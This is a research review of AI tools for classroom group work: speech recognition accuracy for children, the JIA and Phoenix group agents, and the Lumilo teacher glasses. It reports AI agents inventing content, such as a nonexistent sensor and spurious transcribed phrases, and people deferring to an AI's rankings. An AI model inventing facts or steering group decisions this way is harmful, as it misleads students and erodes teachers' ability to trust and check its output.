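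Ordinary public schools are now trying the software too. At least three Texas districts use it, according to *Texas’ Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool* (Churchill, 2026). By the fall of 2026, more than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina were on the platform. These schools can't remove students who struggle, and they don't offer the prizes that Alpha's private campuses do.

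Houston's school district, the largest in Texas, is piloting the software at two schools. Its superintendent, Mike Miles, told The New York Times that students had spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities. Miles still wants AI to be part of what the district offers.

The overrun matters because Alpha's argument for software is that it frees time for everything else. If students have to reach a target before they stop, the slowest will lose the most time with their classmates, though they may need that time as much as anyone. A school that wants to protect its group activities could end the software session at a fixed time, even if some students haven't finished.

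## What AI can hear and see of students working together

To help a group, an AI has to detect what the students are saying, who is speaking to whom, and whether they are making progress. A teacher who stops at a table takes in much of this at once, but software usually does it in steps. A microphone records the group, and programs then separate the speakers, turn their speech into text, identify whom each remark is for, and assess the group's progress. An error in one step can cause errors in the steps that follow.

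One remark from an American middle school shows how speech recognition can go wrong. Students were programming a sensor, and one said, "okay so you get rid of the show number", apparently meaning a command in their program. Southwell, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Feasibility of Automatic Speech Recognition for Modeling Student Collaborative Discourse*, ran the remark through three commercial speech recognition services as part of the University of Colorado Boulder's research on AI for groups.

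### Recording the group

The Colorado researchers put a microphone costing about $100 on each table of two to four students. They didn't give every student a headset because they worried that this would feel intrusive and get in the way of the collaboration. But a table microphone also picks up the next table's conversation. Southwell and colleagues cite measurements that put speech in a typical classroom anywhere from 7 decibels quieter than the background noise to 5 decibels louder. At the quiet end of that range, the noise has about five times the power of the speech.

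Newer speech recognition systems are still less accurate when speakers are far from the microphone or the room is noisy. *FFASR* (2026) simulated how recordings of 15 speakers would sound in 14 furnished rooms. Some systems that had been almost equally accurate close to the microphone differed sharply in accuracy in the simulated rooms, and heavy noise led to transcripts full of words nobody had said. Speakers moving around caused a smaller increase in errors. A product's performance in a quiet office is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in a classroom with six groups talking.

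### Telling the students apart

The software next has to match each stretch of speech to a student. *Walking through Discussions* (2026) describes a system that does this live. It cuts each group's audio into five-second pieces and compares the voices with samples the students recorded beforehand. Shorter pieces often cut a remark off, while longer ones delay the results.

Matching voices to individual children is difficult even when the AI doesn't have to do it live. *Multimodal Speaker Identification in Classroom Environments* (Chrzan, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on recordings of eight mathematics classes. The system could tell the teacher from the students 99% of the time. It named the right student for 39% of student remarks using voices alone, and for 50% when it also used clues from the transcript.

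Much of the difficulty is that students say so little at a time. About half of their remarks lasted a second or less, and the system named the right student for only 41% of these. It was right for 79% of remarks longer than ten seconds, but only 24 of 1,030 student remarks were that long.

Live group work would probably be even harder. In this study, professional transcribers had already written down the speech and marked changes of speaker, and the researchers left out remarks they could not attribute to anyone. Even people with the video and a seating chart could confidently name the speaker of only two-thirds of the remarks. A system like this could show teachers how much of the talking they do, but a chart of how much each student says would be unreliable.

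Results also vary a lot with the recording. In *ChildVox* (2026), a set of tests on children's speech and other sounds, the best model's error rate for working out who spoke when was 18% on one collection of recordings and 43% on another.

### Turning speech into text

Researchers usually judge a transcript by its word error rate. They compare it with a person's transcript and count the words that the software replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I). They then divide the total by the number of words in the person's transcript (N):

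word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The remark about the show number has nine words. The three services that Southwell and colleagues tested turned it into this:

| Service | Transcript | Replaced | Left out | Added | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev.ai | okay so you get rid of the sharon remember | 2 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| Google | okc get rid of the sheriff | 2 | 3 | 0 | 56% |
| IBM Watson | okay | 0 | 8 | 0 | 89% |

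Rev.ai's transcript has the lowest error rate of these, but it gets wrong the only two words that explain what to get rid of. An AI that relied on any of these transcripts could not have helped. The error rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors, and the software can add any number of them.

Across 32 five-minute recordings of 30 students, the three services' average word error rates ranged from 84% to 95%. Most errors were missing words. When one student asked, "no do i put it in there", none of the services returned anything. The researchers also marked the beginning and end of each remark by hand, which a live system would have to do automatically.

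Southwell and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pairs of students wore headsets, but the word error rate was still 78% in a classroom, compared with 54% in a laboratory.

A year later, Cao, Ganesh and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Errors in Small Group Classroom*, tested OpenAI's speech recognition program, Whisper, in the same kind of lesson. Its word error rate was 85%, about the same as Google's 82%. Whisper returned nothing for 12% of the remarks, compared with 38% for Google, but it added many more words that the students had not said.

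Error rates have since fallen considerably. In *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0* (2024), a system trained on classroom audio had error rates of 30% and 39% on two collections of classroom recordings. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews two studies in preschool classrooms with error rates of 15% and 18% for children, close to the 15% and 12% for adults. It also describes using another program to find the stretches where someone is talking and transcribing only those, because Whisper tends to invent speech during silences. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026) gives error rates between 5% and 50% for the best current models for children.

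None of these studies repeated the Colorado test, so some of the improvement may come from easier recordings. *Exploring ASR and Large Audio Language Models for Transcribing Peer Discourse* (Sun and Liu, 2025) looks more directly at group work, using recordings that 38 groups of university students in China made on their own phones. In the five recordings checked in detail, Whisper's word error rate ranged from 2% to 43%. In the worst one, people were speaking only about a third of the time, and Whisper added words nobody had said, including "Please like, subscribe, and share". Five recordings are very few, and the speakers were adults using Mandarin. Still, a school will probably get good transcripts from some groups and poor ones from others.

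Sun and Liu also tried two large audio language models, which take in sound directly and are supposed to understand a conversation as well as transcribe it. Both did worse than Whisper. One mostly wrote chatbot-style replies instead of a transcript, so its word error rate reached as high as 427%.

### Which students the software gets wrong

Speech recognition makes the most errors with young children. In *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025), Whisper's word error rate was 85% for kindergartners, 38% for first graders and 18% for fourth graders. The rate was higher again in grades six to ten, at 22% to 30%. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* reports that models with error rates as low as 5% for adults reach 11% to 18% for children.

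Training speech recognition on children's voices narrows the gap but does not close it. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes an app for children learning to read Bambara, a language of Mali. After training, most of the remaining errors came from children under ten. Observers nevertheless judged the app fit for continued use in nine of ten classroom trials. Recognition is easier in a reading app than in a group agent because the app can compare the child's speech with a known text.

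Disability also affects accuracy. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found higher error rates for children with more severe symptoms of autism. Among children with similar symptoms, error rates were about the same for those aged eight and under as for older ones.

The clearest evidence on race comes from adults. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, compared Whisper's transcripts of Black and white tutors in American schools, matching remarks by length, sound quality and the speaker's approximate age. The word error rate was 48% for Black tutors and 39% for white ones. A gap remained when both groups said the same phrases, so the cause was probably the sound of their speech rather than their choice of words. In one set of recordings, further training on equal amounts of speech from both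 groups reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 7.

Southwell and colleagues found that differences between students explained no more than about 3% of the variation in errors. That is mildly reassuring, but all 30 students had the same teacher in one suburban district, and the services made many errors for nearly everyone. The same paper cites research showing that non-native accents lower accuracy. A group agent would be most likely to miss the words of a student like Carlos, who stammered in his second language in the first jigsaw class.

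### Judging how the group is doing

A transcript doesn't show whom a remark is for. Chrzan and colleagues' system uses names as clues. If a teacher asks, "What do you think, Jason?", the next speaker is probably Jason. But Trinh, He and Whitehill point out in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* that speech recognition often gets names wrong. Students at a table can also show whom they are talking to by looking at each other, without using names.

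Software can also try to identify which earlier remark each new one answers. Naim, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Actionable Pedagogical Feedback*, did this for mathematics lessons, using transcripts made by people. They warn against looking only for academic moves such as making a claim or giving evidence. In their earlier work, more than half of all remarks fit none of those categories, yet many guided the conversation or acknowledged what someone had said.

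The final step is to judge the state of the group. A program can detect silence without understanding a word, and it can detect uneven participation if it can tell the voices apart. As early as 2016, Smith, Bratt and colleagues investigated in *Spoken Interaction Modeling for Automatic Assessment of Collaborative Learning* whether patterns of speech in 30-second segments could predict how well students were collaborating. But a program that measures only the amount of talk cannot distinguish a silent group that is stuck from one that is reading.

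The software needs students' words to tell whether they are off task. Cao and colleagues trained a language model to distinguish remarks about the lesson from off-task ones like "Do your dino singing." On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.27, the model scored 0.49 with a person's transcript and 0.43 with either service's. It still did better than guessing with the services' transcripts, even though most of the words in them were wrong.

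The low score with a good transcript is more worrying. Today's much larger language models would probably do better, but the task is unclear. The two people who labeled each remark agreed only 65% of the time on whether it was about the lesson. Examples of students who are stuck may also be scarce. In the data Cao and colleagues used for training, only three remarks counted as a student asking for more information or admitting confusion.

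Errors in the transcript can also make these judgments unfair. Experts who read human transcripts of Ezema's tutoring sessions found productive teaching moves, such as asking a student to explain, in 27% of Black tutors' remarks and 23% of white tutors'. Software using Whisper's transcripts found them in 20% for both groups. The difference in the experts' ratings could be due to chance, but the automatic ratings were less accurate for Black tutors. If the same happens with students, a group agent could underrate the contributions of students whose speech it transcribes badly.

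### What cameras add

Much of what students say makes no sense to a listener who can't see their hands. D'Mello and colleagues give the example of a student who points and says "that one there". In the Colorado recordings, a student says, "and now put this in this thing", and even a perfect transcript would not show which object goes where.

A camera could help with this, and with spotting students who say little but follow everything. D'Mello and colleagues developed one scheme for recording what gestures mean and another for coding signs such as whether a quiet student is engaged. People can label videos using these schemes, and models can learn from the labels. But the institute's first AI for classrooms, which looks for evidence that students are keeping to agreements about how to work together, used only speech when they described it in 2024, though they expected to add nonverbal information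 later. There is therefore better evidence that cameras are needed than that they are accurate in an ordinary classroom.

D'Mello and colleagues also want AI to understand facial expressions. European schools could not use this to detect boredom or frustration, because EU law bans inferring students' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Students also have reservations about being watched. Young people who helped design the institute's AI at first wanted it to keep other students on task, but changed their minds when the researchers asked whether they would want it to intervene in their own behavior.

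### When students work with their hands

Hands-on activities make every step harder. In Sun and Liu's study, two of the three recordings of seated discussions had word error rates of 2% and 6%, while the two from an engineering task had 31% and 33%. Students in the engineering task moved around, spoke spontaneously and used numbers and English technical terms. When one student read out a network address, Whisper's transcript repeated part of it over and over.

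In an experiment or a construction project, the most important information may never be spoken. Students building a bridge from straws can work well together for several minutes just by handing each other pieces, and a system that only measures talk might report a silent group. It would also miss a joint that is about to fail or, in a chemistry lesson, a sleeve near a flame.

Sport and play take students away from the table, so a fixed microphone is of little use. Young children at play also shout, laugh and speak in fragments. In *ChildVox*, accuracy varied widely between speech and other childhood sounds. The 2025 review of early childhood recordings describes a model for toddlers' speech that got 60% of speech sounds wrong, though it was tested on only two children at home. Even with better transcription, a teacher will still have the advantage of seeing the whole room during these activities.

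### What better models can and cannot fix

Better models will probably keep making fewer errors in transcribing children's speech, particularly if they are trained on more of it, but suitable recordings are scarce. *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (2025) draws on 5,235 hours of audio from fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics classes, but the original transcripts left out all names and some other words, and did not show accurately when people spoke. The microphones hung around teachers' necks or stood in fixed places such as a corner of the room, positions poorly suited to recording a quiet conversation between four children.

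Models can also get better at detecting unreliable transcripts, which is the aim of *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*. A group agent with that ability could stay silent when a transcript seemed unreliable, which would be safer than giving advice based on misheard speech.

A better model cannot recover speech that the microphone did not pick up, and a one-second "yeah" contains little information about who said it. Schools can improve the recording by moving microphones closer or spreading the groups out, but this requires money or space.

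Consent also limits what AI can record. In the eight classes that Chrzan and colleagues studied, the share of students with permission to be recorded ranged from 50% to 100% for audio and from 39% to 100% for video. Processing the sound on a device in the classroom might reassure some parents. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) describes a system that picks out the teacher's speech on a smartphone, without needing a voice sample or sending the audio elsewhere. The system separates the teacher from the students, but a group agent also has to tell the students apart.

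A table microphone records everyone within range, including students who don't have permission to be recorded. The Colorado researchers dealt with this by seating consenting students together. If a teacher did this every week, permission would determine who works with whom, which conflicts with the jigsaw method's aim of mixing students who would not otherwise choose each other. The alternative is to form the groups first and leave the AI off at any table where a student lacks permission.

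## Letting AI take part in a group's discussion

Even if an AI can hear a group well enough to follow the discussion, somebody has to decide what it should say, to whom, and when it should keep quiet. A teacher makes these decisions anew at every table, whereas the designers of a group agent make most of them before the lesson, usually without having met the students.

### Choices in designing a group agent

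A group agent can act as an expert who supplies facts, a facilitator who guides the discussion, or a peer with its own opinions. Some systems divide these roles between agents. *LLM Bazaar* (2025) describes software for building group agents and gives the example of a programming exercise in which one agent tutors students on the content and another encourages everyone to take part. A designer can tell an agent to give short hints at first and explain more fully only if students are still stuck after discussing the hints.

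An agent can also join for only part of an activity. In Chuang, Hsu and colleagues' *Rethinking Jigsaw Method with Partially Engaged AI*, the AI joins only the expert groups, where it answers questions as a knowledgeable peer. This suits the jigsaw well because students can clear up misunderstandings before teaching the rest of their group, and the AI doesn't do that teaching for them.

An agent can wait for students to ask it for help, or it can speak up in response to what they are doing. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2026) describes CollaBot, which does both while helping university students write essays together. Waiting avoids interruptions, but the groups that most need help may not ask for it. Students in Tennessee rarely asked their AI tutor anything, and the children who mocked Carlos would probably not have asked a chatbot how to treat him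 better.

The agent can address the whole group or one student. A question to one student may bring in somebody quiet, but the agent has to detect who has been quiet, and software still often mistakes one child's voice for another's. A person can also approve each remark before students see it, an approach researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder tried with their Jigsaw Interactive Agent (JIA).

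### How the Jigsaw Interactive Agent decides what to say

The Colorado researchers began by studying jigsaw lessons without AI. In *Designing an AI Partner for Jigsaw Classrooms*, Cao, Dickler and colleagues examined 56 activities run by 18 teachers in 12 schools. Each student learned to program one sensor, for sound, soil moisture or air conditions, and then explained it to the rest of the group. Students filled in worksheets on what data each sensor could collect. Only five of 27 sampled worksheets had the right answer for the air sensor. The other answers were incomplete, wrong or vague, such as "measure the outside world". The groups had generally agreed on their answers, so agreement was a poor sign that they understood.

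The researchers wanted an agent that would mostly stay quiet. It would step in with remarks such as "What do you think, Student A?" when students went off task, the discussion died down or one student dominated. If a student got stuck while explaining a sensor, the agent could bring up material from that student's expert group.

In *Conversational Agents to Support Collaborative Learning*, one of JIA's developers describes how the team went through classroom recordings with teachers and other experts to learn when they would step in and what they would say. Experts then played the part of JIA, watching groups over video and typing messages in its name, while the students believed they were dealing with a computer.

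*Piecing Together Teamwork* (Doherty, Perkof and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts sent 143 messages in 20 sessions, or about seven per session. They waited an average of 3 minutes and 25 seconds between messages. About half of the messages came while students were brainstorming ways to use the sensors.

The researchers labeled what students had been doing in the minute before each message. They found three common situations: students were working separately or off task, sharing what they knew, or stuck. They then trained a program to recognize these situations, as well as good collaboration that needed no message, from ten-second segments of conversation.

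The program was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. But 59% of the snippets in the original data showed good collaboration, so a program that always stayed quiet would have been right more than half the time on those recordings. Only 4% showed students working separately or off task, and 2% showed them stuck. When problems are this rare, even a fairly accurate program will raise many false alarms. To reduce them, JIA responds to the situation it detected most often over the last minute. A language model then writes the message from the recent conversation, a description of the situation and a suggested type of response.

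### Testing JIA with an expert approving its messages

In the Colorado experiment, 145 students aged 12 to 17 did the sensor jigsaw at a university laboratory. They worked in 58 groups of two or three, each on a shared computer. Twenty-one groups had no agent. In 17 groups, the AI wrote messages and an expert decided which ones to send. In the other 20, an expert wrote the messages in JIA's name.

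The AI proposed about 16 messages per session, and more than half never reached the students. The expert sent six unchanged and one after editing it, usually to make it shorter. The expert rejected between five and six, some because the AI had made things up, such as a light sensor that was not part of the activity. The expert held back another three, about a fifth of the total, only because they came at a bad time.

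Only the groups with expert-written messages reported clearly less social loafing (leaving the work to others) than the groups without an agent. Groups with the moderated AI did not differ clearly from either, though Doherty and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent reduced loafing. They suggest that an expert could see a student slumped in a chair and type a message at once, while the AI could use only the students' speech. The groups did not differ clearly in students' trust in their teammates, how safe they felt to speak up, or how they rated their teamwork.

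Some of the experiment's results favored the AI. Software that rates conversations gave the moderated AI groups higher scores than both other conditions for respect and for moving the group's thinking forward. The differences were about 0.06 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Students in these groups said "I" and "me" less often than students without an agent, which the researchers take as a sign of collaboration.

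These scores are hard to interpret. The researchers considered expert help the gold standard, yet groups with expert-written messages scored no higher on respect or thinking than groups with no help. The AI may really have been better at encouraging this kind of conversation, or, as the researchers suggest, the students may have picked up its more formal style.

The team also appears to have used the 20 expert sessions to build the agent. If so, those sessions took place before the AI sessions, and the team did not randomly assign groups to an expert or the AI. The experiment did not test what each student had learned. According to the summer 2025 issue of iSAT's *SAT Snapshot*, a newsletter from the institute behind JIA, the team has since scored the groups' worksheets and is studying how the scores relate to moments when students look at the same thing.

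Each expert in the laboratory watched one group. At the same rate, a teacher with six groups would have to judge nearly a hundred proposed messages during one activity while walking around the room.

### JIA in middle school classrooms

In early 2025, the Colorado team took JIA into an English class and a mathematics class. Students were learning how people and software moderate online games. Each student read about one method, such as using volunteers or having AI look for certain words. The groups then ranked the methods from most to least effective.

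The winter issue of iSAT's *SAT Snapshot* (2025) describes two versions of the agent. One used rules to choose from messages that people had written in advance, and the other used a language model to write new ones. Students found the first repetitive, and the second sometimes misunderstood the conversation, but both started some useful exchanges. In one group, the second version posted a question about how volunteer moderators compared with the AI moderation the group had discussed earlier. One student began reading the question aloud, and another started to explain what the two had in common.

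At the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, the team reported on 49 middle school groups that used JIA in this lesson, 41 of which provided usable data. A microphone and webcam recorded each group, and the AI gave feedback every minute. The researchers sorted the groups by how often they interacted with the agent and looked closely at the five most active.

Students in those five groups often read the messages out word for word. Some messages amused, surprised or annoyed them. The groups sometimes worked the feedback into their discussion and sometimes barely acknowledged it. The student at the computer, who received the feedback and read it out, did much to shape how the others responded.

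Whoever sits at the keyboard can skip the AI agent's messages or turn them into a joke. If that student already dominates the group, the agent may worsen the imbalance, even when it asks for everyone's opinion. A teacher could have students take turns at the keyboard, as the pairs in Sierra Leone did from one lesson to the next.

The researchers looked closely only at the most active groups, where JIA was used most, so their findings are weak evidence about the typical group. They also had no comparison groups without the agent. JIA gave feedback every minute, more than three times as often as the experts in the laboratory thought necessary, so some of the annoyance may have come from the frequency of the messages rather than their content.

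### Phoenix, an agent that talks

A spoken remark reaches everyone at the table but also interrupts them. Phoenix, a voice agent built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows both effects. In *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration*, 33 teachers tried it in groups of three, with a laptop in the middle of the table. They discussed their favorite fruit, ranked items to save from a sinking ship, and then thought of three more items that would help them survive.

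The designers told Phoenix to keep its remarks to about 20 words and to build on the group's ideas. Before each reply, a language model checked the last eight lines of conversation to judge whether somebody had just spoken to Phoenix. Phoenix still interrupted, and one teacher said the group treated it "like a smoke alarm that needed its batteries changed". Another compared it to a young child breaking into an adult conversation. Phoenix was also slow to reply, so some groups carried on without it, and one group whispered so that it wouldn't hear.

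Some teachers found the AI, Phoenix, useful. It pointed out that a sextant is no help to people who can't use one, and it reminded groups of what they had already decided. One teacher liked that it spoke up when others might be too embarrassed to. But teachers disagreed about whether it should challenge weak arguments or speak only when asked.

Although many teachers didn't accept Phoenix as an equal, some let it settle their disagreements. One group couldn't decide between a rope, a fishing kit and a mirror, so they asked Phoenix and changed their ranking. In another group, a teacher said they let Phoenix choose the order because the decision wasn't essential. The researchers interpret this as automation bias. Students who know less about a topic than their teachers might defer to Phoenix even more.

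The teachers also worried about using Phoenix in their own classrooms. They expected middle school students to provoke it for fun, and perhaps to lose interest once the novelty wore off. One teacher would "probably throw the computer out the window" if Phoenix insisted on a wrong version of the group's ranking and the teacher had to argue with it in front of the class.

The participants were adults at a single workshop and were probably more curious about technology than most teachers. The study is useful for finding problems to look for, but it can't show how often students would run into them.

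### Accents, voices and robots

*Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Phoenix, apparently at the same workshop. Some groups heard a British accent, some an Indian accent and some an African American one. In a survey, teachers rated the versions about equally for competence, politeness and personality. With only 31 replies, the survey could have missed small or moderate differences.

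The teachers' drawings of Phoenix differed more. Of the 17 who heard the Indian or African American accent, 12 drew a person, while nine of the ten who heard the British accent drew a machine. The researchers also studied a video of one group for each accent. The group that heard the British accent used Phoenix as a source of information, and the group that heard the Indian accent came to ask for its views as they would a colleague's. The group that heard the African American accent treated it partly as an authority and asked it to approve their list, but lost patience when it kept getting their ranking wrong.

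A different researcher ran the sessions for each accent, so the difference may come from the researcher rather than the accent. Two groups that should have heard the African American accent accidentally had no sound and could only read Phoenix's words. They had the same researcher as the groups that did hear it, so comparing them is fairer, though it tests the effect of having a voice rather than the effect of the accent. One of the six teachers without sound drew a person, compared with five of the six who heard the voice. This suggests that a voice makes people think of the agent as more human, but the comparison involves only four groups.

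Phoenix's role also seemed to depend on how a group first used it. The group that first chatted with it about fruit later asked for its opinion, while the group that first tested its limits never settled on a role for it. Ravi and colleagues advise teachers to explain at the start what the agent is for and how it should take part. This takes almost no effort and seems sensible whether or not accents matter.

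A robot would give the agent a body. Phoenix's designers chose not to give it one because earlier research, including work by Ackermann and colleagues (2025) on AI tutors, had linked physical appearance to how people see an agent's authority. Seeing a tutor as human can make learners more engaged at first, but it also affects how much they trust it. A robot could turn toward a student or raise a hand before speaking, which might make it less abrupt than a laptop. But it could also distract students from each other, and it would have the same trouble following the conversation. The evidence about tutors gives schools little reason to buy robots for group discussions.

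### Groups with AI compared with groups without it

Evidence in favor of group agents existed before large language models became common. *Agent-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 paper on students who program together, reports that in earlier studies, students learned more with agents that responded to their group's conversation than with fixed instructions or no support.

Several recent experiments have examined how AI changes a discussion. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), 217 university students discussed a moral dilemma about a self-driving car in groups of three. Some groups were entirely human, while others had an AI teammate that was either supportive or contrarian. Both kinds of AI kept the discussion closer to the topic, but changes in students' final decisions depended mainly on their opinions beforehand, not on whether they had an AI teammate. This is reassuring for anyone who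 fears that an AI teammate will talk students into its view.

*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) randomly assigned groups to the same three conditions and found that the AI's manner affected how people argued. Groups with a contrarian AI more often connected objections with qualifications, while those with a supportive AI more often connected claims with reasons. The researchers conclude that the AI influenced the argument without upsetting the balance of the discussion. A teacher might therefore want a contrarian agent for a group that agrees too quickly and a supportive one for a group that makes claims without explaining them.

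However, the participants didn't know that one of their teammates was an AI until the experiment was over. A school would presumably tell children when they are talking to a machine, and they might then value its remarks less. The teachers who whispered so that Phoenix wouldn't hear them knew it was a machine. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a related experiment on writing a film plot, used a ten-minute text chat. Experiments that hide the AI in a short text chat may therefore make it look better than it would in a classroom.

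*When Peers Outperform AI (and When They Don't)* (Morris and Maes, 2026) examines the effects of replacing classmates with AI altogether. Thirty-six undergraduates learned graph theory, the mathematics of networks, 24 of them with other students and 12 with AI. Morris's *Interaction Quality in Peer and AI Learning* reports that good discussions with other students produced more curiosity and engagement than AI did, while poor ones had worse results than AI. Nobody assigned students to good or poor discussions, so differences between the students may explain part of this result. If the pattern holds, AI could help most in groups that are working badly and do the most harm in groups that are working well.

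The Colorado experiment comes closest to comparing a group agent with a teacher, but its experts typed messages to one group at a time. A fair test for schools would have a teacher move between several groups, with and without the agent, and measure what each student learned and how well the groups worked together.

### When a correct remark does harm

An AI can make a correct remark at the wrong moment in a discussion, and checking its messages for accuracy, as some schools do with one-to-one tutoring, would not catch this. Suppose two students disagree about whether a sound sensor could help detect a wildfire. To persuade each other, they have to explain what the sensor measures and what a fire does. If the AI gives the answer at once, they write it down and stop arguing. Five minutes later, the same remark might confirm what they had worked out or correct a mistake neither had noticed.

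In a jigsaw, an AI that answers early can also make a student unnecessary. If it gives the facts on Carlos's card, the others can ignore him. The research assistant in Austin instead reminded them that they needed him. An agent could do the same by asking Carlos a question that helps him explain, or by showing his notes only to him.

Students may also begin talking to the AI instead of each other. *Is AI quietly eroding the social core of student teamwork?*, an essay from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes students who ask AI to summarize or clarify what their teammates have written. The essay argues that students learn from having to ask a teammate what they meant. It does not measure how much they lose by asking AI instead, but the loss would be especially serious in a jigsaw activity.

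One remedy is an agent that responds with questions instead of answers. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026) describes one used by pairs of students working on science and computing problems. Its questions sometimes led students to reason with each other instead of with the agent. But students expected direct answers, so the researchers stress that teachers need to explain how the agent works. The study was exploratory and doesn't show that the questions improved learning.

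The teachers who tried Phoenix suggested a simpler approach, in which it would ask "Can I add something?" or show a light when it had a remark to make, so that students could finish their thought first. The students could also decline, which would protect a good argument from interruption but might let a group keep avoiding the work.

Faster software would fix Phoenix's delays, but it would not help the agent distinguish students who have paused to think from students who have given up. Until agents can do this more reliably, it seems safest for them to speak only when students ask for help or the discussion has clearly stalled, and then to ask a question before giving an answer. An agent this cautious will miss some groups in trouble, so the teacher still has to visit the tables where it has said nothing.

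## Giving the teacher a view of the class and control of the AI

A group agent has to decide when students need help, and it often gets this wrong. Another approach leaves that decision to the teacher. Software monitors the students' work and suggests where the teacher should look, and the teacher sets limits on any AI that the students use. Mistakes then tend to do less harm. After a false alarm, the teacher can glance at a table, see that nothing is wrong and move on, while a group agent would already have interrupted the discussion.

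### Glasses that showed who was struggling

The main test of this idea predates classroom chatbots. In 2018, Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University published a trial of smart glasses called Lumilo. While students solved equations on computers with an intelligent tutoring system, a teacher wearing the glasses saw icons above their heads. A red question mark meant a student seemed unlikely to master a skill without help outside the software. The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning* describes other icons, such as a "Zzz" for a student who had done nothing for two minutes and a warning about students who clicked through the hints without thinking. The teacher could tap in the air to open a screen showing a student's weak skills and recent errors.

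*Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes the trial, which involved eight teachers, 18 middle school classes and 343 students. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to one of three conditions. In some classes, the teacher wore the full glasses. In others, the teacher wore a version without icons or analysis, which only let them see any student's screen from across the room. In the rest, the teacher walked around without glasses. All the students used the same tutoring software for two lessons and took a 15-minute test before and after. The analysis covers the 286 students who missed no part of the study.

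Students learned more when their teacher had the full glasses than in either of the other conditions. But according to The Hechinger Report, the limited glasses alone produced more than half the gain. The British education magazine Tes reports that students were also less likely to "game" the mathematics program when their teacher wore the limited version, perhaps because they knew the teacher could see their screens. Holstein and Aleven plot the gains in a chart and don't convert them to standard deviations, so they are hard to compare with the gains from AI tutors.

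With the full glasses, the icons led teachers to spend much more time with students who had scored low on the first test, and those students gained more than similar students in the other classes. Students with high first scores did about as well in all three conditions. In classes where teachers used the glasses, their visits to students lasted only about 24 seconds on average, and teachers often just asked a question such as "So what should you do next?"

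This is one of the few experiments to vary what the teacher does while the AI stays the same, but it lasted only two lessons and tested students on one topic immediately afterwards. The teachers had all taught middle school mathematics for at least five years and had used AI tutors before, so the trial doesn't show what a new teacher, or a guide who didn't know algebra, would do with the same icons.

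Follow-up research has been slow. The Hechinger Report says Holstein was about to start a large national study when the coronavirus closed schools. *Teacher noticing and student learning in human-AI partnered classrooms* later analyzed how teachers in ten classes used the glasses to look at students, visit them and open their detail screens. Opening the detail screens was most strongly linked to learning gains, but teachers chose which screens to open, so doing this may not have caused the gains.

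A grant of nearly $2 million is funding a successor, Lumilo 2, until June 2027. *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), from IES, the research arm of the U.S. Department of Education, describes two experiments planned for about 60 classrooms. The first will compare live information with information that doesn't update during the lesson. The second will test whether it is useful to add suggestions about whom to help and how. Teachers in every group will have some version of the tool, so students' reactions to the device should matter less than they did in 2018.

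### What to show, and when to interrupt

Teachers helped to design the original glasses, and their reactions can help anyone choosing a dashboard. For *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity*, Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019) began by asking five teachers what superpowers they would like. All five wanted to see students' thought processes and to know who was really stuck. They said raised hands were a poor guide, because students often raised them without needing help, while many who needed it most kept quiet. Teachers were less interested in the usual estimates of how much of a skill each student had mastered, because these gave them little to act on. The glasses therefore showed examples of a student's errors beside the software's diagnosis.

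The same teachers disliked the idea of a system that would tell them to spend less time with one student and more with another, but they welcomed a display that gave them similar information and left the decision to them. Teachers who tried more realistic versions did ask for suggestions, including questions they could use to start a conversation with a stuck student. Teachers may object more to being managed than to being advised. Lumilo 2's second experiment should show whether the advice helps.

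Designers also have to decide what triggers an alert, and their first definition is unlikely to be right. To refine theirs, Holstein and colleagues replayed recorded lessons on the computers in an empty lab while teachers walked around in the glasses and said what they would do. At first, the "struggling" icon depended on a student's recent error rate. The researchers added signs that a student was avoiding hints or was still stuck after using them well, and made the icon glow brighter the longer the student stayed stuck. Teachers also wanted to adjust the alert threshold, because they could handle fewer alerts in a chaotic class.

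Displays can also work without a headset. An, Holstein and colleagues describe classroom lamps whose light shows teachers how they have divided their time among students. A similar display might suit a jigsaw lesson. Software still has trouble judging from a recording whether a group is stuck, but it could fairly easily track which table the teacher has not visited for ten minutes.

### Changing the AI during the lesson

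Teachers may also need to change how the AI responds to students during a lesson. *ClassAid* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for programming classes that gives the instructor four settings. The AI can offer hints and questions, supply working code, choose between the two itself, or stay silent. The instructor can change the setting for one student or the whole class, and students can see which setting applies to them.

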